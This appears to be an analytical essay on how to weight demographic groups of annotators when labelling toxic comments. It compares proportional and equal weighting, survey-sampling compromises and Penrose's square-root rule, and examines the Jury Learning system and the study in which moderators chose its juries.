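Proportional quotas do not help D either. Twelve jury seats divided in proportion to population come to 7.2, 3, 1.68 and 0.12, which round to 7, 3, 2 and 0, leaving D with none. An equal jury has three seats for each group.

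D is so small that leaving it out of the proportional jury hardly changes the expected score, which is 0.367, compared with 0.366 for the whole population. But nobody finds out what D thinks or, if the jurors talk to one another, why nine in ten of its members object.

With only 12 people, a jury's decision also depends a good deal on which members of each group are on it. Suppose jurors vote independently and seven votes are enough to remove the comment. The 7-3-2-0 jury would remove it about 10 per cent of the time. The 3-3-3-3 jury would remove it about 48 per cent of the time and tie in another 25 per cent, so equal seats make removal nearly five times as likely.

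#### Blau's index

Blau's index, from sociology, is one of the measures of egalitarian diversity that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga mention. It is 1 minus the sum of the squared group shares, which is the probability that two jurors picked at random with replacement belong to different groups. With K groups, its maximum is 1 − 1/K.

For the equal jury, the index is 1 − 4 × (3/12)² = 0.75, the maximum for four groups. For the proportional jury, it is 1 − (49 + 9 + 4)/144 = 0.57. The population's index is 0.56.

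The index does not reliably show when a small group is absent. A jury with 7, 3, 1 and 1 members from groups A, B, C and D scores 0.58, while a jury of 4, 4, 4 and 0 scores 0.67 despite having nobody from D. Counting D's seats directly shows whether D is represented. A within-group index also cannot detect under-representation, which courts measure in other ways.

### What one person's vote is worth

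Equal weighting gives each group 25 per cent of the total. D has 1 per cent of the users, so each of its members counts for 25 times as much as under a rule that weights every person equally. A has 60 per cent, so each of its members counts for 0.42 times as much. A member of D therefore counts for 60 times as much as a member of A, because A is 60 times as large. Members of B count for exactly one person each, and members of C for 1.8.

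Group D contains one user in a hundred. If everybody in D changed their label from "not toxic" to "toxic" and the other groups' labels stayed the same, the proportional score would rise from 0.357 to 0.367, while the equal score would rise from 0.3125 to 0.5625. Under equal weighting, D therefore decides whether the comment is removed, which happens when more than 75 per cent of D call it toxic.

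Giving a small group a large weight also creates an incentive to misreport group membership. Suppose there are a million users, of whom 10,000 belong to D. If 10,000 people from A who don't find the comment toxic say they belong to D, D's score falls to 0.45 and the equal score to about 0.43, which puts the comment back up. The proportional score stays at 0.366 because these people still have the same opinion and one vote each. A platform that relies on self-reported membership would have to account for this before giving a tiny group a large weight.

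### Redrawing the groups

One objection to equal weighting is that it depends on who writes the list of groups. The table shows how the example changes when the platform merges or splits groups, assuming that it scores a merged group by the average opinion of its members and that the halves of a split group think alike.

| Groups on the list | Equal score | Decision at 0.5 | Proportional score |
|---|---|---|---|
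| A, B, C, D | 0.54 | Remove | 0.366 |
| A, B, C and D merged | 0.42 | Keep | 0.366 |
| A and B merged, C, D | 0.59 | Remove | 0.366 |
| A, B, C, D split in two | 0.61 | Remove | 0.366 |
| A split in two, B, C, D | 0.49 | Keep | 0.366 |

Splitting a group can change the result whether the group is large or small. Someone who wanted the comment to stay up could divide A by a distinction such as age or region, and someone who wanted it removed could divide D, without either of them changing a label. The distinctions might be genuine, which makes the problem harder to police because there may be no abuse to point to.

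A platform can reduce the risk by fixing its list before it sees any labels, but the outcome will still depend on the list, even if the platform chose it in good faith.

### How precise is a pool of 120 people?

So far we have treated the four probabilities as known. In practice the platform has to estimate them from a pool of annotators, and the best pool for estimating one score is bad for estimating the other.

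Statisticians measure the problem with the design effect, a term that Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. Kalton, Brick and Lê (2005), in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, define it as the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Variance measures how much an estimate would differ from one repeat of the survey to the next. Dividing the number of people surveyed by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise.

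Their formula for the variance of a weighted average multiplies each group's squared weight by the variance within the group, divides by the number of people sampled from it, and adds up the results. For now, we assume that opinions have the same variance, *S*², within every group.

Suppose the platform recruits 30 annotators from each group but wants the population average. The variance is

*S*² × (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.14² + 0.01²) ÷ 30 = *S*² ÷ 68.

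The weighted average from the 120 annotators is only about as precise as an average from 68 equally weighted annotators. Thirty of the 120 come from group D, which counts for 1 per cent of the average, so their labels contribute almost nothing to it.

Now suppose the platform recruits in proportion, which gives 72, 30, 16.8 and 1.2 people, and wants the equal-group average. Each weight is a quarter, so the variance is

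*S*² × (1/72 + 1/30 + 1/16.8 + 1/1.2) ÷ 16 = *S*² ÷ 17.

The equal-group average from the same 120 annotators is now only about as precise as one from 17 people spread evenly over the groups. D's 1.2 annotators account for almost nine-tenths of the variance. That 1.2 is the average number D would have if the platform drew its pool at random. There is a 30 per cent chance that such a pool would include nobody from D, and the platform then couldn't calculate an equal-group average.

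Recruiting equal numbers from each group wastes less than half the pool if the developer needs a population average, while recruiting proportionally wastes six-sevenths of it if the developer needs an equal-group average. A developer unsure which average it will need should therefore prefer the equal pool, at least if it can find the people.

Kalton and his colleagues give a milder example from household surveys. A country has two regions with 80 and 20 per cent of the population, and a survey takes 1,000 households from each. The design effect for the national average is 1.36, so the 2,000 households give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 1,471. They conclude that, when means and variances are equal across regions, a proportional sample is best for national estimates and an equal sample is best for regional ones.

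#### If opinions vary more in some groups than others

Kalton and colleagues warn against applying the simple formula without checking that variances are roughly equal, and in the example they are not. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is *x* × (1 − *x*), which is about 0.21 to 0.25 in A, B and C but only 0.09 in D, because nearly everyone in D agrees. With these figures the 68 becomes 70 and the 17 becomes 31. The conclusion still holds, though the proportional pool looks somewhat less inadequate. A small group that is nearly unanimous needs fewer annotators than a divided one, but the developer seldom knows beforehand how much a group's members agree.

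With 30 annotators per group, the equal score in this example has a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of 0.04. The score of 0.5375 is less than one standard error above the threshold, so the platform could not be confident that the comment belongs above it. The platform would need about 560 annotators, 140 from each group, for the same score to be two standard errors above the threshold. The proportional score of 0.366, estimated from a proportional pool of 120, is already three standard errors below the threshold. This is not a reason to prefer proportional weighting in general, because on another comment the equal score could be the one far from the threshold.

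### Oversampling and reweighting

Survey researchers usually oversample small groups and reweight afterwards. The United Nations' *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries* (2005) recommends sampling small groups at a higher rate when sampling in proportion to population would yield too few people for a usable estimate. Each person then gets a base weight equal to the inverse of their chance of selection.

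In the pool with 30 annotators from each group, an annotator's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. An annotator from A gets a weight of 0.60/0.25 = 2.4, one from B gets 1, one from C gets 0.56 and one from D gets 0.04. The weighted average of the 120 labels estimates 0.366, whereas the unweighted average estimates 0.5375 because the groups were recruited at unequal rates.

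Oversampling lets the platform estimate D's own score more precisely without having to give D a quarter of the say. With 30 annotators from D, the standard error of that score is 0.05. With one, it would be about 0.3, which is too large to be useful. However, oversampling makes the population average less precise, equivalent to sampling 68 people instead of 120.

Reweighting works badly in the other direction, when a platform recruits proportionally and later decides on equal weights, because a single annotator may then hold D's entire 25 per cent. If the other groups have their expected scores, the total is 0.5625 when that person answers "toxic" and 0.3125 when they answer "not toxic", so one crowdworker decides the case. This is a practical worry because many real annotator pools have very few minority members.

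Oversampling does not settle which weights to use. The survey handbook can recommend population weights because a national statistics office wants to know a fact about the nation, such as its poverty rate. There is no such agreed target for a moderation label. Even after the most careful recruitment, the platform still has two scores from one dataset, on opposite sides of the threshold, and statistical theory can't determine which to use. If the platform chooses the weights after seeing both scores, it is in effect choosing the label.

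### How many labels does each comment need?

Each comment goes to only a few annotators, so a group can be well represented in the pool and still have no annotator on most comments. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated this in *NUTMEG*.

NUTMEG is a statistical model meant to separate real disagreement between groups from careless labelling. Older models of this type, like majority vote, assume each item has one correct label, whereas NUTMEG assumes it has one for each group. It estimates how often each annotator answers carelessly and infers each group's label from the answers of its more reliable members.

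In the first simulation, 150 artificial annotators, 80 per cent from a majority and 20 per cent from a minority, labelled 500 items, with five labels on each. The researchers varied how often the groups truly disagreed. As disagreement increased, majority vote and four established models still recovered the majority's labels well but got more of the minority's wrong. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups, though it was still less accurate for the minority. Estimates of annotators' reliability from MACE, the established model closest to NUTMEG, correlated at 0.58 with their true reliability, compared with 0.81 for NUTMEG's estimates. A developer who screened annotators with MACE could mistake good minority annotators for careless ones and dismiss them.

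In the second simulation, the researchers varied the minority's share of the pool from 10 to 50 per cent and the number of labels per item from 3 to 15. The groups disagreed on a fifth of the items, and annotators answered carelessly about a tenth of the time. Five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's opinion with 92 per cent accuracy when it made up 30 per cent of the pool, but more than 15 were needed when it made up 10 per cent.

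These two results fit a simple calculation. Five labels at 30 per cent and 15 labels at 10 per cent both give each item an average of 1.5 labels from the minority. In both cases, roughly a fifth or a sixth of the items get none. If the same relation held for a group of 1 per cent, like D, each comment would need about 150 labels from a random pool. The developer would learn more about D's view from three labels by members of D, a fiftieth as many. Ivey and colleagues likewise conclude that developers should secure enough annotators from each group before buying more labels.

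NUTMEG's 92 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the two groups in this simulation agree on 80 per cent of items. A method that always gave the minority the majority's opinion would therefore be 80 per cent accurate. NUTMEG makes three-fifths fewer errors than that method would.

The simulated minority's opinion is also unusually easy to estimate, because all of its members agree whenever they pay attention. Real communities are less uniform, as the low agreement over reclaimed slurs in the study by Chance and colleagues suggests, and a divided group would need more labels. On real ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted groups' judgments of politeness better than models trained on majority votes, but for offensiveness the method of aggregation made no significant difference. The researchers had first removed every group that supplied 5 per cent of the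 annotations or less, so the test would have excluded a group the size of D.

NUTMEG produces a label for each group. A developer that wants a single label still has to combine them.

### Between equal and proportional

A platform can choose a middle option between the extremes. Survey statisticians often need national and regional figures from the same survey, so they have worked out several compromises for dividing a sample between large and small regions.

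A minimum-seats rule gives every group its population share or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger, and the groups above the minimum share the remaining seats in proportion to their sizes. With a minimum of one seat in 12, D gets one seat and A, B and C share the other 11, getting 7, 3 and 1 after rounding. C loses a seat to D only because of rounding, which would not happen with larger juries. Surveys use a minimum for a technical reason. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* points out that a proportional sample can leave an area with fewer than two people, and the surveyor then cannot calculate a standard error from that area's own data.

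Costa, Satorra and Ventura (2004), in *Improving both domain and total area estimation by composition*, divide part of the sample among groups in proportion to their size and the rest equally. If *k* is the fraction divided proportionally, a group with population share *p* gets *k* × *p* + (1 − *k*)/K of the sample, where K is the number of groups.

Kish proposed in 1988 that a group's share of the sample should be proportional to the square root of *p*² + 1/K², where *p* is the group's share of the population and K is the number of groups. For a tiny group the second term dominates, so its sample does not shrink to nothing.

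*Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* (Molefe and Clark, 2015) describes a family of rules in which each group's sample is proportional to its population raised to a power from 0 to 1. A power of 1 gives proportional shares, 0 gives equal shares, and ½ gives shares proportional to the square root of population.

These are rules for recruiting people, and they become rules for weighting people only if the platform averages the labels without correcting for how it recruited. The next table treats them as weighting rules.

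| Rule | Weight of A, B, C, D (%) | Score | Weight of one member of D relative to one of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 60, 25, 14, 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Minimum of one-twelfth | 55.6, 23.1, 13.0, 8.3 | 0.41 | 9 |
| Square root | 44.3, 28.6, 21.4, 5.7 | 0.42 | 8 |
| Half proportional, half equal | 42.5, 25, 19.5, 13 | 0.45 | 18 |
| Kish's rule | 42.2, 23.0, 18.6, 16.2 | 0.47 | 23 |
| Equal | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.54 | 60 |

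All four compromises leave the comment up. A mixture would take it down only if the proportional part fell below about 22 per cent. If the threshold were 0.4, all four would take the comment down, and only the proportional rule would leave it up. Where two rules disagree, a compromise between them gives the same decision as one rule on some comments and the same decision as the other on the rest.

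Molefe and Clark tested their allocations on the 26 cantons of Switzerland, whose populations run from 15,000 to 1.23 million. With a total sample of 10,000, the smallest canton would get about 21 people under a proportional plan and 385 under an equal one. The researchers scored each plan by its combined error over the cantons and, in some runs, the nation. When every canton's figure counted equally and the national figure was ignored, the proportional plan had more than twice the error of the equal plan. When the figures for large cantons counted much more than those for small ones, it had about half the error of the equal plan. Setting sample sizes in proportion to a well-chosen power of each canton's population did almost as well as the best plan a computer could find. Guaranteeing every canton at least 113 people raised the error by at most 4 per cent in the runs that ignored the national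 figure.

That last finding suggests that guaranteeing a small group a modest minimum number of seats does little harm to the other estimates. But the best power depended on how much each canton mattered, which the researchers had to specify.

*On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) describes a method in which the surveyor sets how precise each group's figure and the overall figure must be, and a program finds the smallest sample that meets those requirements. Suppose the platform wants a standard error of 0.05 for each of the four groups. It needs 84 people from A, 96 from B, 99 from C and 36 from D, or 100 from each if it has no idea beforehand what they think. Group size barely affects these numbers as long as the group is much larger than the sample, so the platform needs about as many members of D as it would if D made up half its users.

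### Penrose's square-root rule

The square root also appears in voting theory, with a different justification. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946 for the United Nations General Assembly, where each country casts one vote on behalf of all its citizens. According to *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007), he defined a citizen's voting power as the probability that their vote changes the outcome if everyone else votes at random.

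A citizen can swing their own country's vote only when the other citizens are evenly divided. If the others vote by coin toss, the probability of an exact tie is about 0.08 when there are 100 of them and about 0.008 when there are 10,000. In a country 100 times larger, each citizen has a tenth of the chance, so individual power is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. To make up for this, a country's power in the assembly should be proportional to the square root of its population.

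Penrose wanted every person to have equal power, and he used the square root to correct for groups voting as blocks. The resulting weights lie between proportional and equal, but he did not intend them as a compromise between persons and groups.

When there are only a few groups, block voting can give them power out of proportion to their size. If A, B, C and D cast block votes in proportion to their size, A wins every vote with its 60 per cent and the other three have no power. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives an example with weights of 12, 9, 6 and 2, where the last member can never affect the result and the other three have equal power.

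Square-root weights for the four groups are 7.75, 5, 3.74 and 1. With these, A wins if any other group joins it and loses if all three oppose it. If the groups vote at random, A is decisive three-quarters of the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. D therefore has as much power as B, with a fifth of the weight. This result depends on a very small margin, because A and D together have 8.746 against 8.742 for B and C. If A had 59.9 per cent of users and B had 25.1, D would have no power. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* acknowledges that finding weights that produce the intended powers is a complicated optimisation problem. Penrose's square roots approximate the answer, and they work better when there are many groups and none is dominant.

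The more serious problem is the assumption that people vote independently. Kirsch's *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* calls a system of weights fair if the assembly's vote comes as close as possible to the result of a popular vote. It proves that a group's fair weight is its expected margin, the average number by which the winning side within the group outnumbers the losing side. This is the net number of people the group's delegate speaks for, after subtracting those who disagree from those who agree.

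The example comment shows why this works. Of every 100 users, A contributes a margin of 24 against calling the comment toxic and B a margin of 5 against, while C contributes 1.4 in favour and D 0.8 in favour. The total is 26.8 against, the same margin as in a popular vote of 63.4 to 36.6. A real assembly has to set its weights before it knows the question, so it can only use margins averaged over many questions.

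When members of a group vote independently, the expected margin grows with the square root of the group's size, and Penrose's rule follows. If a shared belief, such as a common religion, inclines them to vote the same way, and is equally strong in groups of any size, the margin grows in proportion to size, and so do the fair weights. Kirsch also finds cases in between, where the shared belief weakens as groups get larger.

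Gelman and his colleagues used American and European elections to test the assumption that people vote independently, and rejected it. Large electorates produced fewer close results than coin-tossing would predict, and the probability of casting a decisive vote was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters. They concluded that proportional weights are roughly fair and that square-root weights give people in large jurisdictions too little voting power. A defender of Penrose can answer that a constitution should not build in today's voting patterns. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) grants that Penrose's square-root law would fail if votes were strongly correlated, but treats independent voters as a reasonable ideal for a system meant for the future.

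That defence is weaker for a moderation panel, which has no constitution to protect and can change its weights next month. The assumption that members vote independently is also least plausible where group weights matter most, on comments that members of a group tend to read in the same way. And a platform doesn't need block votes. It can average the individual labels with population weights, which gives every user the same influence without Penrose's correction.

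## Jury learning: an experiment in choosing the panel openly

All of these weighting rules require a platform to know what each group thinks of each comment, but most comments have no ratings from small groups. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed filling these gaps with predictions. Its system learns how each annotator in a dataset rates comments and predicts how that person would rate a new one. Whoever is building the classifier then picks a jury of these simulated annotators, seat by seat.

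The paper, published in spring 2022, is the founding experiment in setting group weights openly, because the researchers also asked content moderators to pick juries and recorded their choices. They argue that an ordinary classifier also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to label the data, but that nobody chose it deliberately. They cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, once the test took account of people outside the majority. A classifier cannot agree with everyone when people disagree, so somebody has to decide whose labels it follows.

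Some developers put off that decision by building models that report the percentage of annotators who would call a comment toxic. The percentage doesn't show who disagrees, which a moderator still needs to know when deciding whether to keep or remove the comment. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying, found that one shared model of this kind fitted both men's and women's judgements slightly better but left the gap between the two groups unchanged.

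The jury experiment used ratings from Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They recruited 17,280 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and paid each a dollar to rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan on a scale from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). The dataset has 107,620 comments. Participants also answered questions about their gender, race, politics, religion and experience of harassment.

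### How a simulated jury reaches a verdict

The system works in five steps:

1. The model turns the comment into a list of numbers that represents its content. It also learns a list of numbers for each annotator and for each group the annotator belongs to.
2. A network designed for recommender systems combines these lists and predicts the score that the annotator would give, much as a film service predicts a viewer's rating. A film service can usually see what other viewers thought of the film. Here every comment is new, so the model has to rely on how the annotator rated similar ones.
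3. The user fills 12 seats, describing each juror by one or more traits, such as "conservative" or "Black woman".
4. The system draws 100 juries at random from the annotators who fit those descriptions and averages the predicted scores within each jury.
5. It reports the median of the 100 averages, along with how the juries' verdicts varied. In the experiment, a comment was toxic if this median was 1 ("slightly toxic") or more.

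Taking the median protects the verdict from a few odd juries or from bad predictions about a few annotators. It does not help if the model is wrong about most members of a group.

Each seat carries a twelfth of the weight, however many annotators or users share the juror's traits. Choosing the jury's composition therefore also sets each group's weight, whereas an ordinary annotation project makes these decisions separately. Twelve seats are too few to give a very small group its exact share, but the system allows a larger jury if the dataset has enough annotators.

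Coyne treats jury learning as a clear case of giving annotators authority, since its creators justify it by asking who should decide rather than who is likely to be right. But this relies heavily on a model's predictions of how the annotators would vote. The annotators took a survey about online comments. They never saw the comments for which the model predicts their votes, and they can't change their minds after hearing another juror.

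### Changing the seats with the comment

In a conditional jury, some seats depend on whom the comment concerns. Gordon and colleagues give a short program in which six jurors are permanent and six vary. If a tweet contains the hashtag #metoo, the six varying jurors are women, and if it contains #blm, they are Black. In an invented scenario, the founder of a news-sharing site and her users agree to fill four of the 12 seats according to the news category, so four women join the jury for articles on women's rights.

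This is a normic arrangement, since it gives extra weight to people because of their relation to the subject. That extra weight can be larger than it seems. If three of the six permanent jurors are women, a #metoo tweet goes to a jury of nine women and three men. The arrangement also depends on identifying the subject correctly, and a hashtag is a poor guide to whom a comment attacks.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated that step. One part of their system predicts which groups a comment targets, and another predicts how annotators from those groups would rate it. On 100 hand-labelled comments, the first part identified exactly the right groups 58 per cent of the time and at least partly the right ones 81 per cent of the time, so a panel chosen this way would have come from entirely the wrong groups on about a fifth of comments. The system's error in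 predicting the targeted group's average rating was 0.59 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators.

A counterfactual jury shows how much the jury would have to change to reverse the verdict. Of all the divisions of the 12 seats among groups that put the average on the other side of the threshold, the system picks the one with the smallest sum of squared changes in each group's seats. Squaring favours changes spread across more groups. Moving two seats from one group to another gives a sum of 8 (2² + 2²), while taking one seat from each of two groups and giving them to two others gives only 4.

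Suppose a smaller group makes up 15 per cent of a platform's users. The model predicts that its members would give some comment an average score of 1.5, and that everybody else would give it 0.8. A proportional jury has two members of the smaller group, after rounding, and averages 0.92, so the comment is not toxic. With three members the average is 0.98, and with four it is 1.03, so the counterfactual jury has four. An equal jury would have six, so the proportional and equal rules give different verdicts on this comment. If the smaller group's score had been 1.1, even six seats would have given an average of only 0.95, and both rules would have given the same verdict.

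Gordon and colleagues propose counterfactual juries to explain single decisions. A platform could run the same calculation over a whole dataset to count how many of its decisions depend on whether groups get proportional or equal seats.

### How accurate the predictions are

The researchers tested the model on 5,000 comments held out of training. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted score and the annotator's actual score. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody, had an error of 0.90 points. The error fell to 0.81 for a version of the jury model that was given each annotator's groups but not their identity, and to 0.61 for the full model. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest came from using the individual's ratings of other comments.

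| Annotators | Number in the test | Error of standard classifier | Error of jury model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

The standard classifier predicted Black annotators' ratings much less accurately than those of the other groups, and the jury model removed most of that difference. The jury model also did well for Hispanic annotators, the smallest of the four groups, which is some evidence that it does not simply assign the opinions of large groups to small ones. The smallest subgroup in the test, conservative Hispanic men, had only 54 annotators. They gave about 120 ratings, assuming the test's average of about two per person, so any error figure for them is rough.

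Averaging over a jury cancels some individual errors. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, the predicted average was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. This is accurate enough for clear cases, but when the threshold is 1, a comment with a predicted average of 0.9 or 1.1 could easily belong on the other side.

Later work partly confirms these results. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, reached the same error of 0.61 on the same dataset with a different design. But their newer language model had an error of only 0.75 when given the text alone, so about half of the jury model's original advantage may have come from comparing it with a weak classifier.

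Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, rebuilt the jury model and tested it on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity ratings for which it was invented. The jury model depends heavily on people's past ratings, and in that test only 40 per cent of the annotators appeared in both the training and test data, compared with 85 per cent or more in the other four datasets. The test is therefore not a strict replication. Still, the researchers' own model did better with the same low overlap, so the original design is not especially good at predicting the ratings of annotators missing from its training data.

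### The juries that moderators chose

For the other half of the experiment, the researchers recruited 18 people who moderate communities on Discord, Reddit or Twitch and paid them $40 each. All were under 35, twelve were white and four were non-binary. They imagined a social media company called YourPlatform, looked at a sample of comments and filled in a form with 12 jury seats. For each seat they could choose among four genders, seven racial categories and four political affiliations, with "other" as one of the options in each list. Two moderators used "other" to mean "anyone", so the researchers analysed only the juries of the remaining 16.

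The dataset's implicit jury, meaning the average make-up of the people who had rated each comment, was 74 per cent White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times its share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors.

The 31.5-fold increase in non-binary jurors adds fewer seats than the 2.9-fold increase in jurors who were not White, because the dataset had hardly any non-binary annotators to begin with. If 26 per cent of the implicit jury was not White, 2.9 times that share is about 75 per cent, or nine seats in 12. Only about 1 per cent of the participants in the survey by Kumar and colleagues were non-binary, and about half a per cent in a sample that other researchers later drew from it, so 31.5 times the implicit share is roughly two to four seats.

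Both results are close to what equal seats would produce. Equal places for all seven racial categories would give non-White jurors a little over ten of the 12 seats, and equal places for four genders would give non-binary people three. However, the form listed the categories side by side without population figures, so the moderators may well have divided the seats evenly because they had no other guide. According to the study's description of the task, they saw sample comments but no information on who used YourPlatform, so they could hardly have built a proportional jury even if they had wanted one.

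The allocation of political seats suggests that the form does not fully explain the moderators' choices. About 40 per cent of the dataset's annotators were liberals, and dividing seats equally among four affiliations would have cut their share to 25 per cent. In the moderators' juries, the shares of liberals and conservatives did not change significantly, though independents lost seats and "other" gained some. A consistent egalitarian would treat politics like race, but the moderators seem to have moved seats mainly towards groups they saw as disadvantaged, which is closer to a normic idea of diversity.

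The moderators' written explanations contain both ideas. Thirteen of the 16 mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten said they had prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted. Four wanted more members of minorities, and one wanted fewer members of groups that might harm them. To explain why some groups had more say than others, seven moderators cited relevant experience or knowledge, and six cited marginalisation or past harm.

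The count of 13 is weaker evidence for equal shares than it looks, because one researcher sorted the answers into themes and this theme combines several aims. Someone who wants "diversity" may be happy with one juror from each group, while someone who wants "fairness" may mean proportional seats. The sample comments also drew attention to the groups under attack, which probably encouraged the ten to favour those groups.

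The study shows that 16 moderators, mostly white and young, did not reproduce the mix of people in a crowdsourced dataset when they were free to choose their own juries. None of them had to choose between a proportional jury and an equal one. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset does not match the US census on every trait, so departing from its mix is compatible with any of the three notions of diversity. The moderators' choices are also weak evidence of which panels the public would accept.

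### How many decisions changed

Using the 16 juries in the model instead of the standard classifier changed 13.6 per cent of decisions on average. The comments whose label changed tended to be more contested. Two annotators picked at random disagreed about them 46.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for the other comments. Six of the moderators had expected their juries to find more comments toxic, but the 13.6 per cent includes changes in both directions, so it does not show whether they did.

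This result may not come only from giving small groups more seats, because the moderators' juries also used a different prediction model from the standard classifier. The jury model was more accurate even for panels made up of the dataset's ordinary annotators, so it would presumably have changed some labels even if the seats had stayed the same. To isolate the effect of group weights, the researchers would have had to run a proportional jury and an equal jury through the same model and count the disagreements.

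The choice of comments probably raises the figure too. Kumar and colleagues deliberately collected comments that people were likely to dispute. Half of the comments in their dataset scored between 0.5 and 0.8 on an existing toxicity classifier, the range where raters in a pilot study had agreed least. A new jury would change a smaller share of decisions on a platform's ordinary traffic, where most posts are harmless.

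However, the form let moderators choose jurors by gender, race and politics but not by religion or sexual orientation, which might have made more difference. Kumar and colleagues estimated how each trait affected the odds that someone would call a random comment toxic, holding the others constant. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, and 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ people as for others. Belonging to a racial minority raised the odds by a factor of only 1.13, and gender made no significant difference. These are averages over all kinds of comments, though, and race may matter much more when the comment is about race.

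#### Seats that nobody could fill

Before counting the changed decisions, the researchers had to drop an average of 4 per cent of the seats, or about half a seat per jury, because moderators had asked for more people with some combinations of traits than the dataset contained. The missing jurors had rare identities, so the final juries were a little less diverse than the moderators intended.

The model can only predict the judgments of people already in the data, so it cannot make up for a small group by inventing jurors. When a group is too small, the interface prompts users to collect more data. Agreement among the 100 sampled juries does not show that a small group is well covered, because all the juries draw on the same annotators. If those few people are unusual, the same error will affect every jury.

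The published results by group include no separate error figure for non-binary annotators, whose share rose most. Averaged over all the jurors that moderators picked, the model's error was 0.62, against 1.05 for the standard classifier. Later studies of the same ratings, using other models, disagree about how well non-binary annotators' ratings can be predicted. Fleisig and colleagues list non-binary people among the groups whose ratings their model predicted best. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) reports worse predictions for them than for men or women, but only 23 of its 5,002 annotators were non-binary, and the scores for this group varied widely from run to run. A platform that gives such a group a quarter of the seats is relying on predictions about very few people.

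### Does the jury stereotype its members?

Reserving a jury seat for a "Black woman" seems to imply that Black women think alike. Gordon and colleagues discuss this risk as the ecological fallacy, which is inferring an individual's views from a group's average. Their main reply is that the system models individuals. It fills the seat with a particular annotator, and the interface shows where that person's views fall within the group's range. Resampling the jury shows how often the verdict would differ with other people who fit the same description.

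The accuracy figures partly support this reply, since the full model clearly learns more than group averages. But the final median is still a single verdict, and the researchers concede that users may mistake it for the opinion of the groups on the jury.

The original experiment compared the full model with one that had group information alone. It did not test whether group information improves a model of individual annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in a different kind of model by adding information on annotators' gender, age, education or sexual orientation. Accuracy did not improve significantly, and assigning people to groups at random worked about as well as using their real ones.

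Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Beyond Demographics*, which used a large language model on five other datasets. Demographic details helped mainly when an annotator's combination of traits was unique in the data, so that the description in effect identified that person. For annotators who were not in the training data, the details added almost nothing.

Choosing jurors by group can still matter despite these results. Even when group membership doesn't help predict the ratings of a person whose past ratings are known, it can affect a verdict, because a jury with different people on it may have a different average. But the results do undermine using a demographic description in place of a person. Each seat needs a real annotator who has rated some comments, though perhaps not many. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, a 2026 paper,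 describes work by Kanclerz and colleagues in which even a small number of ratings on highly controversial texts was enough for personalised models to beat general ones.

Attitudes may also be a better basis for allocating seats than demographic traits. Fleisig and colleagues found that the most useful fact about an annotator was whether they thought toxic comments were a problem, with race second. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) drops demographic categories and clusters annotators by how much they agree. The inventors of jury learning hoped for something similar, a way to find the different viewpoints in a dataset that doesn't record who the annotators are. But if each cluster got equal seats, the panel's makeup would still depend on how finely someone had divided the annotators. A cluster of people who agree also has no obvious claim to equal treatment as a group.

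### Who picks the jury

The most serious objection is that whoever chooses the jury's composition could abuse that power. Gordon and colleagues accept that this person could leave out a relevant group on purpose, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They claim only that their procedure is better than leaving the choice to chance, and don't promise that its outcomes will be fair. As a remedy, they propose that an organisation disclose the composition of its jury and put the interface online, so that anyone can see how a different jury would have decided. They compare this with a challenge to jury selection in an American court.

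Disclosing the jury's make-up would improve on a dataset whose make-up nobody knows. But disclosure comes after the jury is chosen, and the system makes it easy to choose a jury after seeing its verdicts. In the invented scenario, the founder tries different juries and settles on one whose decisions make more sense to her and her community. She then brings in other people to agree on the final version, an important safeguard that the software does not require. The counterfactual jury could be misused in the same way, because it shows an operator which seats to change to get the opposite verdict. As with the list of groups, fixing the seats beforehand would reduce the risk.

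Even an honest operator can choose a jury badly. Fleisig and colleagues point out that the operator may not recognise whom a comment targets, and may favour jurors who confirm their opinion. Automating the choice avoids some of these problems, but it also hides the decision that jury learning was supposed to bring into the open. A platform might also blame the jury for unpopular removals. Gordon and colleagues reply that whoever deploys a classifier remains responsible for what it does.

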